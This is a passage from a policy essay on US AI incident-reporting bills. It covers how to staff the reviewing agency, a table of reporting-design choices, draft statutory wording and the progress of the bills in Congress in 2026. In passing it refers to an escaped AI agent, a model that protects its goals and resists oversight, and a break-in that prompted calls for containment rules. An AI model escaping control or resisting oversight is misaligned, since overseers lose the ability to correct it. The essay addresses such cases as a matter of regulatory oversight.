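A test can also become so easy for models that it no longer shows whether they are dangerous, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's tests of automated research. Neither Moran's list nor the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident covers such a failure, because it reveals no capability and harms nobody. It should still be reportable, because a regulator who has seen a series of reassuring results needs to know when the test can no longer provide that reassurance.

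Legislators should not name particular tests in the statute. Both bills let officials fill in details by regulation, but federal rulemaking normally requires a public proposal and a comment period, and it often takes more than a year. It would be better for the statute to list the dangers and let the regulator update the required tests by a faster procedure, with a right for companies to challenge the choice afterwards.

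### Agencies without enough experts

A report is useful only if someone in government can understand it. According to Inside Global Tech, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* listed resources for monitoring reports as a likely difficulty.

Reviewing the reports need not take many staff. If six developers each filed 100 reports a year and an analyst spent three days on each, the work would take about eight analysts. These figures are invented, but there are so few frontier developers that the number of analysts would probably stay in the tens. Finding people who can tell an important biological result from a trivial one is harder, because the companies that file the reports want to hire them too. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Another had moved to Anthropic,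 and a member of the report's advisory group had moved to OpenAI.

Funding would help, and a federal law could make large developers pay for the office that reads their reports, as New York does. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of running the registration system. Moran's bill has no fee.

The agency could also use outside experts. Licensed verifiers would do much of the technical work under the FRONTIER Act, and government laboratories already employ people who understand biological weapons. Moran's bill allows the Secretary to share reports with agencies that have such expertise but does not require it. For a biological finding, the law should name the agency that must give an opinion and set a deadline. The shortage of experts is a weak reason to begin with reports of injuries, because an agency that cannot interpret a test result will probably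 also struggle to explain why a model caused a disaster.

### The seven choices for AI findings

For each choice, the table takes the older regime that offers the best starting point.

| Choice | Older regime to copy | What must change for AI | What does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Nuclear parts: a named officer answers for the report | Include contractors and outside evaluators among those who must inform the officer | Discipline by a licensing board, since AI researchers have no licences |
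| Trigger | Pesticides: a new or worse effect than in earlier reports | Compare models by the help they give, the skill of the user and the safeguards that failed | Official safe levels |
| Knowledge standard | Chemicals: information that reasonably supports the conclusion | State that one sound trial can be enough | Waiting for a pattern across many injuries |
| Deadline | Drug trials: 7 days from receiving the information | Start when anyone who understands the result obtains it; allow hours if the model is in use and the danger is imminent | The 60 days that nuclear suppliers get to evaluate a fault |
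| Recipient | Infectious disease: an agency that can protect people nobody has identified | Add security experts and a duty to reply | A direct warning to the victim |
| Permitted use | Aviation: no punishment for inadvertent mistakes reported promptly | Exclude concealment and repeated failures; let regulators write rules from what they learn | Anonymity, because there are so few developers |
| Sanction | Consumer goods: penalties for executives as well as companies | Scale the company's fine to its revenue | Loss of a product licence, unless the law first creates one |

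The trigger, knowledge standard and deadline could fit into one sentence: "When any employee or contractor obtains information that they are able to understand and that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model gives significantly more help with a listed danger than the developer has previously reported, the developer must report it within seven days, whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model."

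That sentence would cover the biological result from the day an evaluator understood it. The company could not avoid the duty by arguing that the model was still on its own servers, that no manager had accepted the result, or that the trial was too small to be certain. The sentence would not cover the escaped agent unless the escape revealed a new level of skill, so the law would also need a list of incidents. The FRONTIER Act's list is a good start. The listed dangers would need a separate entry for new evidence that a model may resist oversight, which would cover the model that protects its goals.

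### What Congress has done

Moran introduced his bill two years after an earlier one on tracking AI incidents. According to *Ross Bill Included in Bipartisan Proposal to Advance American Leadership in AI*, from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, Ross first introduced the earlier bill in 2024 with Obernolte and Rep. Don Beyer, and it later became part of a package of more than 20 bipartisan bills. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary alternative, under which the standards agency NIST would collect reports of AI flaws in a national database. This could help with ordinary software faults, but a company could decline to report an embarrassing result.

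Moran introduced his bill on 25 June, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined as cosponsors in August (PolicyRisk, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, one of those sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

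In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on their own bill. People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) called it the only one with a chance before 2027. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were considering whether to make companies demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm, which would go beyond disclosure.

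The advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. That is a fair criticism of Moran's bill, which would give Commerce no power to delay a model's release even if it learned that the model helps novices work towards a weapon. But if a government waits for agreement on standards before it asks for test results, it will have less evidence to use in writing the standards.

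By the end of September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. On 1 December Terry (2026) reported, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, another appeal to Congress from Anthropic's chief executive and a chilly reception for his proposals outside the company.

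The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Moran, Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce their bills, and could correct the wording when they did.
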